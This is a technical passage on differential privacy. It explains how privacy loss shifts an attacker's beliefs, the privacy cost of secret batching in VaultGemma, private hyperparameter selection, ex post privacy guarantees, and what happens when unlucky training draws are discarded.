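The odds after seeing the output (the posterior odds) are the odds before (the prior odds) times $e^{L(o)}$. A privacy loss of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. An attacker who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends at 7.4 to 1, which is 88%. An attacker who started at 1%, or 1 to 99, ends at 7.4 to 99, which is about 7%.

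| Privacy loss of the output | From a prior of 50% | From a prior of 1% | From a prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.14% | 0.14 in a million |
| 0.05 | 51% | 1.05% | 1.05 in a million |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 7.4 in a million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% | 148 in a million |

The privacy loss determines how far an attacker's belief should move, but the final belief also depends on the starting one. Under pure DP with an epsilon of 2, no output can take an attacker from 50% to more than 88%. Kifer and colleagues recommend roughly this reading of epsilon for policymakers, that taking part changes the odds of a correct guess by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With Gaussian noise, there are always some outputs that move the odds further.

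If the prior is right, the 88% is also a frequency. If training were run many times, half with Alice's record and half without it, her record would have been present in 88% of the runs whose output has a ratio of $e^2$. Epsilon and delta describe all the runs, including those with other ratios.

### Attackers who are unsure about everyone

Few attackers know every record but one. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, let the attacker hold any beliefs about the whole dataset, expressed as a probability distribution over possible datasets.

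Comparing beliefs before and after the release no longer works with such an attacker. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a health insurer that reads a study linking smoking to lung disease and raises the premiums of all smokers. The insurer's opinion of Alice, a smoker, changes a great deal even if she never took part in the study. Counting that as a privacy breach would rule out useful research. They therefore compare two posteriors: what the attacker concludes from the actual output, and what the attacker would conclude from the same output if the algorithm had run with Alice's record replaced by a fixed default value. They measure the gap by *statistical difference*, the largest disagreement between the two posteriors about the probability of any event, which ranges from 0 to 1.

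Their main theorem concerns $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP on a dataset of $n$ records, and it requires $\delta<(1-e^{-\varepsilon})^2/n$. Draw a dataset from the attacker's beliefs and run the algorithm on it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta'$, the statistical difference is at most $\varepsilon'$ for all $n$ people at once, where

$$\varepsilon'=e^{3\varepsilon}-1+2\sqrt{n\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta'=4\sqrt{n\delta}.$$

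For example, with a million records, an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of one in a trillion, $\varepsilon'$ is 0.35 and $\delta'$ is 0.004. So in at least 99.6% of cases, no one's record shifts the probability the attacker assigns to anything by more than 35 percentage points.

That is a large increase in delta, from one in a trillion to one in 250. Part of it comes from covering everyone at once, which multiplies the failure probability by $n$. The square root comes from turning a statement about all outputs together into one about most outputs separately. Delta limits a total, which could come from a few outputs that reveal a lot or from many that reveal a little. The proof needs a threshold for "a lot", and a lower threshold means that more outputs may exceed it. Setting the threshold at $\sqrt{n\delta}$ keeps both the threshold and the probability of exceeding it small.

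The loss in epsilon is worse. Statistical difference never exceeds 1, so the theorem is uninformative once $e^{3\varepsilon}-1$ reaches 1, at an epsilon of about 0.23. Kifer and colleagues set the result aside, objecting that it covers only epsilons below about a quarter and uses a single pair of epsilon and delta instead of the whole curve. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for VaultGemma. The published delta is about twice what the condition allows for 12.7 billion sequences, $\varepsilon'$ would be about 400, and $\delta'$ would be 4.7, which is too large to be a probability.

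### Comparing two posteriors with larger epsilons

Kifer and colleagues also compare two posteriors, but in their imaginary world they replace Jessie's record with a random one instead of a default one. They draw it from the distribution the attacker would expect for her record after learning everyone else's data, so it reflects only what that data implies about someone like Jessie. They then take the ratio of the two posterior probabilities for any given value of her record.

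Under pure DP this ratio lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every output and every prior, even an inaccurate one. With a default record, the factor would be $e^{2\varepsilon}$. If the attacker already knows everyone else's data, the posterior in the imaginary world equals the prior, because the attacker learns nothing from a record generated from their own expectations.

For zero-concentrated DP, which covers Gaussian noise, they prove a bound that holds with high probability. If the data are drawn from the attacker's prior, then for any $\varepsilon$ above $\rho$, the chance that the ratio for Jessie's true record reaches $e^{\varepsilon}$ is at most $e^{-(\varepsilon-\rho)^2/4\rho}$, the same upper limit as for the tail of the privacy loss. The attacker's uncertainty about everyone else's data therefore doesn't weaken the bound.

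Kifer and colleagues developed these results for the US Census Bureau, which published the redistricting data from the 2020 census with $\rho=2.63$. At that setting, the formula allows a ratio of 148 or more with probability up to 59%, which is a very weak guarantee. But the formula has to cover every algorithm with the same $\rho$, including one designed to reveal as much about Jessie as $\rho$ permits. The Bureau added noise to millions of separate counts, and Kifer and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees by considering one attribute at a time.

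Both this theorem and the one from 2008 need a correct prior, and an example that both papers credit to Dwork and McSherry shows why. In Kifer and colleagues' version, a dataset holds 100 people, all of them Hispanic. The attacker is certain that 99 of them are not, and gives the remaining person, Jessie, a 1% chance of being Hispanic. An agency publishes the number of Hispanic people with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the result is 101.3. The attacker considers only two true counts possible, 0 and 1. The result is extremely unlikely under either, but it is $e^{100.8}$ times more likely under a count of 1, so the attacker becomes practically certain that Jessie is Hispanic.

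The real neighbouring datasets have counts of 100 and 99, and the privacy loss at 101.3 for that pair is only 1.8. An attacker with correct beliefs about the other 99 would have moved from 1% to about 6%. Kifer and colleagues call the attacker's false certainty a perceived breach and argue that anyone who sees 101.3 after expecting 0 or 1 should question the prior. That seems right as advice to the attacker, but it is less comforting for Jessie, since an insurer or employer may act on a belief it had no good reason to form.

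### The dispute over confidence intervals

Except for the one for pure DP, these guarantees give probabilities about the output before anyone has seen it. Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about what such probabilities imply afterwards, mostly in connection with confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time over repeated samples. Statisticians disagree about whether one can be 95% sure that a particular interval contains the true value.

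B. L. Welch devised the best-known test case. Two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from a range of width 1, and the task is to locate its centre. The draws fall on opposite sides of the centre half the time, so the interval between them is a 50% confidence interval. But no draw can be more than 1/2 from the centre, so if the draws are more than 1/2 apart, they must be on opposite sides, and the 50% interval is certain to contain the centre.

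Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, retell this as a search for the hatch in the middle of a 10-metre submarine, which has released two bubbles from random points along its hull. If the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, the interval between them must contain the hatch. If they surface half a metre apart, only about 5% of such intervals contain it. When the two draws are a distance $d$ apart in a range of width 1, the interval contains the centre with probability $d/(1-d)$ for $d$ up to 1/2, and always contains it for larger $d$. A quarter of all intervals are longer than 1/2 and so always contain the centre. The rest contain it one time in three, which makes the overall rate exactly 50%.

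Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory of confidence intervals, accepted this. In a 1937 paper quoted by Morey and colleagues, he asked whether a particular interval has the stated probability of containing the true value and replied, "The answer is obviously in the negative." He saw the theory as a rule of behaviour. Someone who always acts as though the interval contains the true value will be right at the stated rate, but this doesn't justify a belief about any single interval. Egon Pearson, quoted in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, likewise held that the probability belongs to the rule and that contradictions arise only when people try to attach it to one interval. Welch also thought his example favoured Neyman, because a slightly trimmed version of the interval excludes wrong values more often than a Bayesian interval that has a 50% chance of containing the true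 value at every distance.

Ronald Fisher held that scientists should use any evidence in their data about how reliable those data are. The distance between the draws identifies what Fisher called a *relevant subset*, a recognisable group of samples in which the success rate differs from the overall one. Robert Buehler and others later found such subsets even for Student's t interval, the standard interval for an average, which succeeds more often when it is wider. In David Cox's 1958 example, perhaps the most persuasive, a coin toss decides whether a laboratory measures something with a precise instrument or a crude one. A scientist who knows that the coin chose the crude instrument would be foolish to report the average error over both instruments, even though that average correctly describes the procedure.

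The conditional view also has a difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A sample belongs to many groups, and the interval procedure may have a different success rate in each. In the narrowest group, which contains only that sample, the interval either succeeds or fails. Morey and colleagues know of only two general ways to avoid contradiction. Neyman's is to refuse to assign a probability to any single interval. The Bayesian way is to condition on all the data, which requires a prior.

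In practice most people do neither. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that misreadings of this kind are common in every population researchers have tested, including people with long experience. According to *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, the meaning of a confidence interval becomes "impossible to describe" once actual numbers replace the random endpoints.

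### What the probability is conditioned on

Neyman's reply suits someone who makes rules for many releases. A regulator who approves thousands of training recipes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a large loss for any given person, can predict how often large losses will occur without knowing which models have them.

Alice's loss in the released model, by contrast, is already a fixed number, so the conditional reply fits her case better, provided that someone can recognise a relevant subset. Sometimes everyone can, as with the algorithm that publishes its whole database with probability one in a million and otherwise publishes nothing. Once the output is released, it shows whether the failure happened. The one-in-a-million figure then no longer describes anyone's situation, just as the 50% figure does not describe a pair of bubbles 9 metres apart.

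An outsider would not know how to detect a large loss from a neural network's weights. Someone who has only downloaded VaultGemma and read its guarantee therefore cannot tell a lucky draw from an unlucky one. For that person, the probability from before the draw is still a sensible degree of belief, as it is for someone looking at a covered coin. They can believe with probability at most $2.2\times10^{-10}$ that a given sequence has a loss above 2.69.

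Between these two cases, different observers of one draw can rightly reach different conclusions. Suppose that Jessie has cancer, that both of her randomized responses, each correct with probability 75%, came out as "yes", and that everyone began with a 10% belief that she has cancer. An insurer that sees both responses multiplies its odds by 9 and arrives at 50%. An employer that sees only the first multiplies its odds by 3 and arrives at 25%. A neighbour who sees neither stays at 10%. Each probability is right given what that observer knows, and none of them is *the* probability that Jessie has cancer, given this run. A privacy loss is likewise always defined for a particular observation, so an observer who learns more about the run faces a different one.

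### VaultGemma's secret batches

For VaultGemma, the list of batches would be the most important extra information, because the stated epsilon of 2 relies on that list staying secret.

The settings in *VaultGemma* are enough to calculate how much this secrecy helps. Each sequence enters an average of 4.08 batches, and the number closely follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that a sequence enters none is $e^{-4.08}$, or about 1.7%.

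Suppose an attacker knows exactly which four batches contained a certain sequence and can see the noisy sum from every step. Suppose also that the sequence's gradient had the full clipped length each time. Each of the four steps is then an ordinary release with Gaussian noise, in which the sequence shifts the result by $\mu=1/0.614$, or 1.63 standard deviations. The mean loss of one step is $\mu^2/2$, or 1.32. Over four steps, the total loss has a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 3.3, and it exceeds 2 in about 84% of draws. At the mean total loss, an attacker who started with 1% confidence ends with 67%.

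This does not contradict the guarantee, which assumes an attacker without the list. For such an attacker, the typical loss is only about 0.05, by the rough calculation in the previous section. So the same sequence in the same run can have a loss of around 5 for an insider with the list and close to 0 for everyone else. This resembles Cox's laboratory, except that here the coin toss stays secret, and the guarantee depends on that secrecy.

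The list would reassure some people, because it would show that about 215 million sequences entered no batch. Blanking out one of these sequences would have left every weight unchanged, given the same batches and the same noise, so its loss is exactly 0 for anyone who has the list. Without the list, even these sequences have a small loss, because an outsider has to allow for the chance that training used them.

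The average loss is 5.3 for someone who sees every noisy sum. Google published only the final weights, and discarding information cannot increase the *average* loss, so it is at most 5.3 for an attacker who has the weights and the list of batches. It may be far lower, but the published epsilon does not guarantee that. The VaultGemma team drew the batches during training instead of preparing them in advance, so a complete list may never have existed as a file. Anyone with the data and the random seed for the sampling could presumably rebuild it, so this seed needs the same protection as the seed for the noise.

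### Who could compute the loss

Calculating the posterior odds requires a value for $L(o)$, which very few people could compute. They would need the training recipe, everyone else's data, and a way to find the probability of the output under both datasets.

With a full record of the run, this is feasible. The losses of successive steps add up, as long as each step's probabilities take the earlier results as given. Let $v_t$ be the clipped gradient of Alice's record at step $t$, and $Z_t$ the noise that training added at that step. If her record was in the batch, the loss of the step is

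$$\ell_t=\frac{\lVert v_t\rVert^2+2\,v_t\cdot Z_t}{2\sigma^2C^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier and $C$ the clipping limit. If her record was not in the batch, the loss is 0. The dot product measures how far the noise happened to point in the same direction as her gradient. Noise in that direction makes her contribution look larger and raises the loss, and noise in the opposite direction hides her.

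This is the loss for someone who knows the batches. Computing it for VaultGemma would require one gradient for each time a sequence entered a batch, about 52 billion in total, all of which training had to compute anyway. A developer who had kept the seeds could repeat the run and record the losses.

The loss for someone who does not know when Alice's record was used takes much more computation. If that person knows the rest of each batch, as standard privacy accounting assumes, each step contributes $\ln(1-q+q\,e^{a_t})$, where $q$ is the chance that her record enters the batch and $a_t$ is the loss that the observed noisy sum would have if her record had certainly been in the batch. Since her record might have been in any batch, the calculation needs her gradient at all 100,000 steps. This is manageable for one sequence, but doing it for all of them would take about 24,500 times as many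 gradients as the training run itself.

The calculation is infeasible from the final weights alone, because many different sequences of steps could have produced them, and their probability is the total over all those sequences, for every possible choice of batches. For a model with a billion weights and 100,000 steps, this is an integral over about $10^{14}$ dimensions, and it has to be computed twice, once with the record in the training data and once without it. The final weights follow a normal distribution with an explicit formula if the training error is a quadratic function of the weights and every step uses all the data without clipping, but there is no such formula for neural networks.

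Even a developer with a complete record would therefore know the loss of the record, which is a different number from the loss of the released weights. Neither loss bounds the other in a given draw. For instance, if Jessie's two responses had been "yes" and then "no", the pair would have a loss of 0 and the first response alone a loss of 1.1. An attacker who uses a membership inference test to find out whether a certain text was in VaultGemma's training data reduces the weights to a single score. The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier that score was with the text than without it. To estimate this, the attacker needs to know what scores other training runs would have produced.

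## Training repeatedly and choosing which model to release

Developers usually train a model many times, with different settings or seeds, and release the one that scores best. The deployed model is still a single draw, but from the distribution of best-scoring models, and a guarantee for a single run does not describe that distribution.

The earlier Gaussian example with $\mu=1$ shows how large the difference can be. The noisy number $x$ is centred on 1 with Alice's record and on 0 without it, and the privacy loss of one draw, $x-\frac12$, exceeds 3 with probability 0.62%. Suppose a developer makes 100 draws and releases the one with the largest loss, perhaps because a high $x$ looks like a good score. The released draw then has a loss above 3 if any of the 100 does, which has probability $1-0.9938^{100}$, or about 46%. If the developer's choice has nothing to do with the loss, the probability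 stays at 0.62%, and the single-run guarantee is compatible with either result.

The 46% treats the winner as if it had been the only run. An observer who knows that $x$ is the largest of 100 draws will expect it to be high and discount it accordingly. For that observer the loss is

$$L(x)=x-\tfrac12+99\,\ln\frac{\Phi(x-1)}{\Phi(x)},$$

where $\Phi$ gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a value. This loss exceeds 3 in about 24% of releases, and its median is 2.3, compared with 0.5 for a single draw.

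Low winners are even more revealing. The largest of the 100 draws is 2.6 or less 63% of the time if Alice is absent but only 0.36% of the time if she is present, so a winner that low is strong evidence that she was not in the data. At an epsilon of 3, the smallest valid delta rises from 0.0015 for one run to about 0.56 for the best of 100.

### What a fixed number of runs costs

As a general rule, epsilons add when the same data is used repeatedly. If each of $m$ training runs satisfies DP with parameter $\varepsilon$, the whole process of training and selecting the winner satisfies it with $m\varepsilon$, since the winner is computed from all $m$ results. The developer keeps the losing models secret, so one might expect a better analysis to give a lower figure.

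Releasing the best model from a fixed number of training runs can weaken the privacy guarantee that each run has on its own. Liu and Talwar (2018) showed this with a small example in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*. One candidate always scores 0.9. Each of its $K$ rivals scores either 0.8 or 0.95, and the chance of a 0.8 is $1/2$ on one dataset and $e^{\varepsilon}/2$ on a neighbouring one. The first candidate wins only if every rival scores 0.8, which has probability $2^{-K}$ on the first dataset and $e^{K\varepsilon}2^{-K}$ on the second. With $K = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these probabilities differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

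Allowing a nonzero delta does not remove the extra privacy loss, even though this outcome would practically never occur with 100 rivals. Liu and Talwar adjust the example so that the steady candidate wins with a probability of about delta, and the privacy loss is still on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)$ times epsilon. That factor is about 14 when delta is one in a million.

Some developers tune the settings without any privacy protection and then train once more with DP. The guarantee then covers only the last run, and the chosen settings can reveal information about the data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial data points and tuned one setting, the penalty for misclassified points. They then added eight outliers to the data and tuned again. Accuracy now peaked at a penalty weight of around 8,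 whereas without the outliers it only fell as the weight increased. Anyone who learns the chosen weight can therefore infer whether the outliers were there. Papernot and Steinke built the example to show this leak, and one setting can reveal only limited information, but a guarantee for the final run does not cover that information.

### Private selection

Liu and Talwar found that the cost falls dramatically if the number of runs is random. Their simplest method works as follows.

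1. Pick a candidate setting at random, train a model with DP, and record the model and its score.
2. Flip a biased coin that comes up "stop" with probability $\gamma$.
3. If it does not come up "stop", go back to the first step.
4. Once it does, release the best model so far, and keep the other models and the number of runs secret.

The average number of runs is $1/\gamma$. If every run satisfies pure DP with parameter $\varepsilon$, the whole procedure satisfies pure DP with parameter $3\varepsilon$, regardless of the average number of runs.

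The proof is short. For a particular output $o$, let $p$ be the chance that one run produces it, $p_{>}$ the chance that one run produces something better, and $p_{\ge}$ the chance that one run produces something at least as good. Summing over all possible numbers of runs gives

$$\Pr[\text{release } o]=\frac{\gamma\,p}{\bigl(\gamma+(1-\gamma)p_{>}\bigr)\bigl(\gamma+(1-\gamma)p_{\ge}\bigr)}.$$

Removing Alice's record changes each of $p$, $p_{>}$ and $p_{\ge}$ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. It therefore changes the numerator and each of the two brackets by at most the same factor, and the whole expression by a factor of at most $e^{3\varepsilon}$.

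If training is run a large, fixed number of times, a mediocre model wins only when every other run does badly. The probability of a run doing badly may differ slightly between the datasets, and these differences multiply across runs. When the number of runs is instead chosen at random, independently of Alice's data, a mediocre winner more probably means that there were few runs.

This explanation does not hold if the attacker knows how many runs there were, because Liu and Talwar assume that an attacker sees only the final output. If a developer announces that the released model was the best of 37, the fixed-number case applies again, and the privacy loss can reach $37\varepsilon$. Publishing a log of all the tuning runs, which would otherwise be good scientific practice, has the same effect.

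The guarantee weakens less if the developer knows in advance what score is good enough. The developer can then train repeatedly until a model reaches that score, and release that model. The probability of releasing $o$ is the probability that a single run produces $o$, divided by the probability that a single run reaches the score. Both probabilities change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the guarantee's parameter becomes $2\varepsilon$, plus a small addition if the developer caps the number of attempts.

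Papernot and Steinke brought the cost down to $2\varepsilon$ without a threshold, by drawing the number of runs from a different distribution. They cover a whole family of distributions with a parameter $\eta$ above −1, and the cost is $(2+\eta)\varepsilon$. Liu and Talwar's coin corresponds to $\eta=1$. Cheaper members of the family more often stop after a single run, as a comparison at an average of 100 runs makes clear:

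| Number of runs | Privacy cost | Chance of only one run |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | $100\varepsilon$ | 0% |
| Geometric ($\eta=1$) | $3\varepsilon$ | 1% |
| Logarithmic ($\eta=0$) | $2\varepsilon$ | 15% |
| Negative binomial ($\eta=-0.5$) | $1.5\varepsilon$ | 50% |

Liu and Talwar prove that a factor of two is unavoidable even in simple settings. Their lower bound concerns procedures that are of some use, so the last row does not contradict it. The procedure in that row half the time makes only one attempt, so it cannot reliably find a good model, and Papernot and Steinke found that it performed very poorly.

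If an attacker starts at 50% confidence, doubling epsilon from 2 to 4 raises their highest possible confidence from 88% to 98%.

These results are for pure DP, which DP-SGD does not satisfy, but Papernot and Steinke also prove versions for Rényi DP. In the example with $x$, if the number of runs follows a logarithmic distribution with mean 100, their formula gives a probability of at most one in a million that the privacy loss exceeds 9.7. The corresponding threshold for a single run is 5.3, so repeated training almost doubles it here too.

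If we know only a run's epsilon and delta, the delta for the whole procedure grows with the average number of runs, because each run is another chance of a severe failure. For a recipe with VaultGemma's delta of $1.1\times10^{-10}$ and an average of 100 runs, delta becomes about $1.1\times10^{-8}$. With 12.7 billion sequences, a procedure could satisfy this delta and still fully expose an average of 140 sequences per release, compared with 1.4 under the single-run delta.

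Papernot and Steinke tried their method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network with DP-SGD and tuned only the learning rate. For each distribution they tried for the number of runs, they repeated the search 500 times. A Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given total epsilon. They conclude that tuning may double or triple the privacy parameter. If that increase is too large, they suggest that developers compromise by stating two guarantees, one for the base run and one for the whole search.

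### Reducing the noise until the model is good enough

With all of these methods, the developer fixes the privacy level and accepts whatever accuracy results. Many developers instead need a minimum accuracy and want the strongest privacy that still allows it.

The obvious approach is to start with a very small epsilon, test the result, and double epsilon until the result is good enough. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) reports that the total epsilon can then be up to four times the smallest epsilon that would have worked. One factor of two arises because the failed attempts count toward the total, and the other because the final epsilon can be almost twice the value needed, which may lie just above the last one that failed.

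The final epsilon here depends on when the process stops. Katrina Ligett, Seth Neel and colleagues therefore introduced *ex post* DP in a 2017 paper called *Accuracy First*. In the form given by Lebensold, Precup and Balle (2024), in *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise*, it attaches a number $\tilde\varepsilon(o)$ to every possible output $o$ and requires

$$L(o)\le\tilde\varepsilon(o)$$

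for every output and every pair of neighbouring datasets. Ordinary pure DP is the special case in which the number is the same for all outputs.

The loss can be much lower than the ex post bound $\tilde\varepsilon(o)$, so a high bound is not evidence of a large loss, though a low bound guarantees a small one. Suppose a statistician publishes a count with Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.1, finds it too inaccurate, and refines it to 0.4. The ex post bound is then 0.4. The loss for Alice's record could be 0.4, 0.1 or −0.4, depending on where the noise fell, but the bound is the same in each case because it has to hold for everyone in the data.

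Ligett and colleagues also showed how to keep failed attempts from adding to the privacy loss. Their method adds correlated Laplace noise, so that each answer is a more accurate version of the one before. Rogers, Samorodnitsky and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) that only the last answer counts toward the privacy loss. The *Brownian mechanism* of Justin Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) does the same with Gaussian noise.

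Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, describe the Brownian mechanism without using stochastic processes. Suppose the first answer has noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the analyst wants to reduce this to 5. The mechanism takes a fresh noisy reading with a standard deviation of about 5.8 and publishes a weighted average, with a weight of 1/4 on the old answer and 3/4 on the new reading. The noise in this average has a standard deviation of exactly 5. The average also contains everything the first answer revealed about the data, so publishing both answers has the same privacy loss as publishing a single answer with a standard deviation of 5.

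This works for a statistic that the analyst computes once and then adds noise to. It does not work for DP-SGD, which adds noise thousands of times during training. Each step depends on the noise added in earlier steps, so a developer cannot remove some of the noise at the end.

Ghazi and colleagues found a method that works for any private training procedure. The developer lists candidate runs, each with its own settings and epsilon $\varepsilon_i$, and draws a secret whole number $k$. Each value of $k$ is $e^{-\varepsilon'}$ times as likely as the one before it, for some small $\varepsilon'$. The developer runs each candidate $i$ with probability $e^{-\varepsilon_i k}$ and releases the best result among those that ran. If that result came from candidate $i$, the ex post bound is $2\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon'$.

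The bound does not depend on the other candidates, even if some that were not selected ran with much larger epsilons. The proof compares a secret number $k$ on one dataset with $k+1$ on its neighbour. Removing Alice's record may make another candidate $j$ up to $e^{\varepsilon_j}$ times as likely to produce a better model, but raising $k$ by one makes that candidate $e^{\varepsilon_j}$ times less likely to run, which offsets the increase. The change in $k$ adds $\varepsilon'$ to the bound for the secret number and $\varepsilon_i$ for the selected model's own chance of running, and training that model adds another $\varepsilon_i$. To find the sufficiently accurate model with the smallest epsilon, the developer ranks all models that reach the required accuracy above those that do not, and ranks the accurate ones by epsilon, smallest first.

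The experimental comparisons are mixed. In one task, Ghazi and colleagues tried to estimate, to within 10%, how many different people had posted in each of many Reddit forums, with a total epsilon of at most 10. With pure DP, their method produced an average of 328 estimates before reaching that limit, compared with 280 for doubling and 207 for the Laplace method of Ligett and colleagues. However, 99% of the Laplace estimates were within 10% of the true count, compared with 91% or 92% for the other two methods. Ghazi and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise with a small delta. On their largest artificial dataset, the Brownian mechanism produced 270 estimates, compared with 174 for doubling and 52 for their own method. They do not find this surprising, since the Gaussian accounting fits such tasks closely.

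The new method had the lowest average epsilon on all three machine learning tasks, which were a regression on Twitter data with a limit on the error, MNIST at 60% accuracy, and a classification task called Gisette at 40% accuracy. Over 100 trials, its average epsilon was between 0.23 and 0.32, depending on the task, compared with 0.38 to 0.55 for doubling and 0.33 to 0.77 for the Brownian mechanism.

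Some of the gap between the new method and the Brownian mechanism may come from how the models were trained. The new method used DP-SGD with many settings to choose from, while the Brownian mechanism added noise to finished models or to summary statistics. The accuracy targets were also modest. The 40% target on Gisette is worse than guessing, because the dataset's two classes are equally common.

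### Why the bound has to be part of the output

An ex post bound is useful to the recipient of a model only if it still holds after any further processing of the model. Räisä and colleagues found that the earlier work had neglected this requirement and that the usual notation made it hard even to state. If $\tilde\varepsilon$ is a function of the original output, it no longer applies once someone has compressed or summarised that output.

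Their example is a Brownian mechanism that publishes an answer together with its final noise level, which implies a bound between 0.1 and 10. If someone deletes the noise level, the only safe bound for the answer alone is 10, even if the process stopped with a bound of 0.1, because any answer could have come with any noise level.

They solve this by making the bound part of the output, so a procedure returns a pair: a result and an epsilon. Later processing may change the result in any way, but it cannot change the original epsilon. The privacy loss has to cover the whole pair, because the epsilon can also reveal information. Suppose training normally reaches the required accuracy early and reports an epsilon of 0.1, but takes longer and reports 1 if Alice's unusual record is in the data. An epsilon of 1 then reveals that her record was used, whatever is in the model.

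With this notation, Räisä and colleagues could check which definitions have post-processing immunity:

| Definition | Requirement | Immune to post-processing | Covers the Brownian mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure ex post | The loss never exceeds the reported epsilon | Yes | No |
| Probabilistic ex post | The loss exceeds it with probability at most delta | No | Yes |
| Approximate ex post | The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ inequality, with an epsilon that varies by output | Unknown | Yes |
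| Ex post Rényi | A limit on the exponential average of the excess loss | Yes | Yes |

Pure ex post DP excludes the Brownian mechanism because the loss from Gaussian noise has no upper limit. Whitehouse and colleagues used the probabilistic definition, which reduces to probabilistic DP when the reported epsilon is constant, and so it inherits the same failure under post-processing. Ghazi and colleagues and Räisä and colleagues arrived at the last definition in parallel. For some order $\alpha>1$, it requires

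$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{(\alpha-1)(L-\varepsilon)}\bigr]\le1,$$

where $L$ and the reported $\varepsilon$ both vary from run to run. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the loss exceeds the reported epsilon by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-(\alpha-1)t}$. This makes the reported number a slightly soft ceiling. At an order of 20, the loss exceeds it by more than 0.5 in at most about one run in 13,000.

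Räisä and colleagues tested the approach by generating artificial records from Adult, a dataset of census records. They released summary statistics through the Brownian mechanism at seven levels of epsilon between 0.01 and 1, starting from the lowest. At each level they generated artificial data and trained a classifier on it, stopping once a classifier was accurate enough on real validation records.

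The validation records were also private, so the accuracy check had to be noisy. With simple Gaussian noise added to the accuracy, the procedure tended to stop later and reach higher accuracy, while with a technique designed for threshold checks it stopped at smaller epsilons. Over 50 repetitions, the procedure approximately met its accuracy targets and kept epsilon low. Because no record was in both the training and the validation data, the privacy loss of a release was the larger of the losses from training and from the check, rather than their sum.

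### Filters and odometers

A company may use the same data for many analyses, each with an ex post bound. A *privacy filter* combines these bounds into one ordinary guarantee. The company sets a total budget in advance, and the filter subtracts the reported epsilon after each analysis. It allows the next analysis only if the remaining budget covers that analysis's worst case. Suppose the budget is 3 and each analysis has a worst-case epsilon of 2. The first analysis can run, and if its reported epsilon is 0.5, the remaining 2.5 is enough for a second. If the company had instead added up the worst cases in advance, two analyses would have totaled 4, so the budget would have allowed only one.

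The filter guarantees *ex ante* that everything the company releases will together satisfy DP with an epsilon of 3. Lebensold and colleagues built such a filter for pure ex post DP, and Ghazi and colleagues extended the idea to Rényi DP. Rogers and colleagues built one that lets an analyst switch between the Brownian mechanism and ordinary private analyses. They had in mind analysts who publish many counts with a given relative error. A very large count can have a lot of noise added and still meet that error, so it uses little of the budget and leaves more for small counts.

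An *odometer* also adds up the reported epsilons, but it has no preset limit and returns only the total. Räisä and colleagues show how much weaker this is with a procedure that publishes the whole dataset with probability one half and otherwise publishes nothing. An ex post account can correctly report an infinite epsilon in the first case and 0 in the second. Yet the procedure satisfies no ordinary guarantee with a finite epsilon and a delta below one half. Räisä and colleagues note that a 2021 paper by Mathias Lécuyer claims $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP for an odometer, and that this example refutes the claim if it refers to ordinary, ex ante DP.

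An ex post epsilon of 0 after a run that published nothing means that the people in the dataset lost no privacy from that run, but it does not justify letting the company run the training again.

### Discarding unlucky draws

If some draws are unlucky, a developer might want to detect and delete them, then train again. But the decision to release is also an output that depends on the data.

Suppose the developer in the Gaussian example can compute the loss for Alice's record and publishes nothing when it exceeds 3. If her record is not in the data, there is no loss to check, so the rule never applies. The developer therefore publishes nothing in 0.62% of runs with her record and in none without it, so anyone who knows the rule can conclude from a missing release that her record was in the data. Those runs had an average loss of about 3.3 before the rule, and withholding the model makes their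 loss infinite. At an epsilon of 3, delta rises from 0.0015 to 0.0062.

Drawing again until the loss is acceptable prevents information from leaking through a failure to release anything, but it leaves a gap in the distribution. $x$ now never exceeds 3.5 when Alice is present, but it exceeds 3.5 in 0.023% of runs without her, and anyone who sees such a value can conclude that she was absent. Her loss when she is present is now at most about 3.006, but delta is slightly worse than before, at 0.0017. In a real dataset, every record would create its own gap, whose location depends on that record.

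Rules that depend only on the finished model are safer. If the developer trains once and uses no private data to decide whether to publish the model or nothing, then post-processing immunity applies and the original guarantee covers both outcomes.

Training again until a model passes is different, even with such a rule. Papernot and Steinke give an example in which the rule keeps only the outputs with large positive or negative losses. With Alice's record, an algorithm produces outputs A and B with probability 1.35% each. Without her record, it produces A with probability 0.18% and B with probability 10%. In both cases, it produces C the rest of the time. The loss is 2 for A and −2 for B. If the developer repeats the run until the output is not C, the released output is A half the time with Alice's record and 1.8% of the time without it. B's negative loss adds to A's positive loss, which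 rises to 3.3. In general, repeating until a model passes can double epsilon, as in the threshold method of Liu and Talwar.

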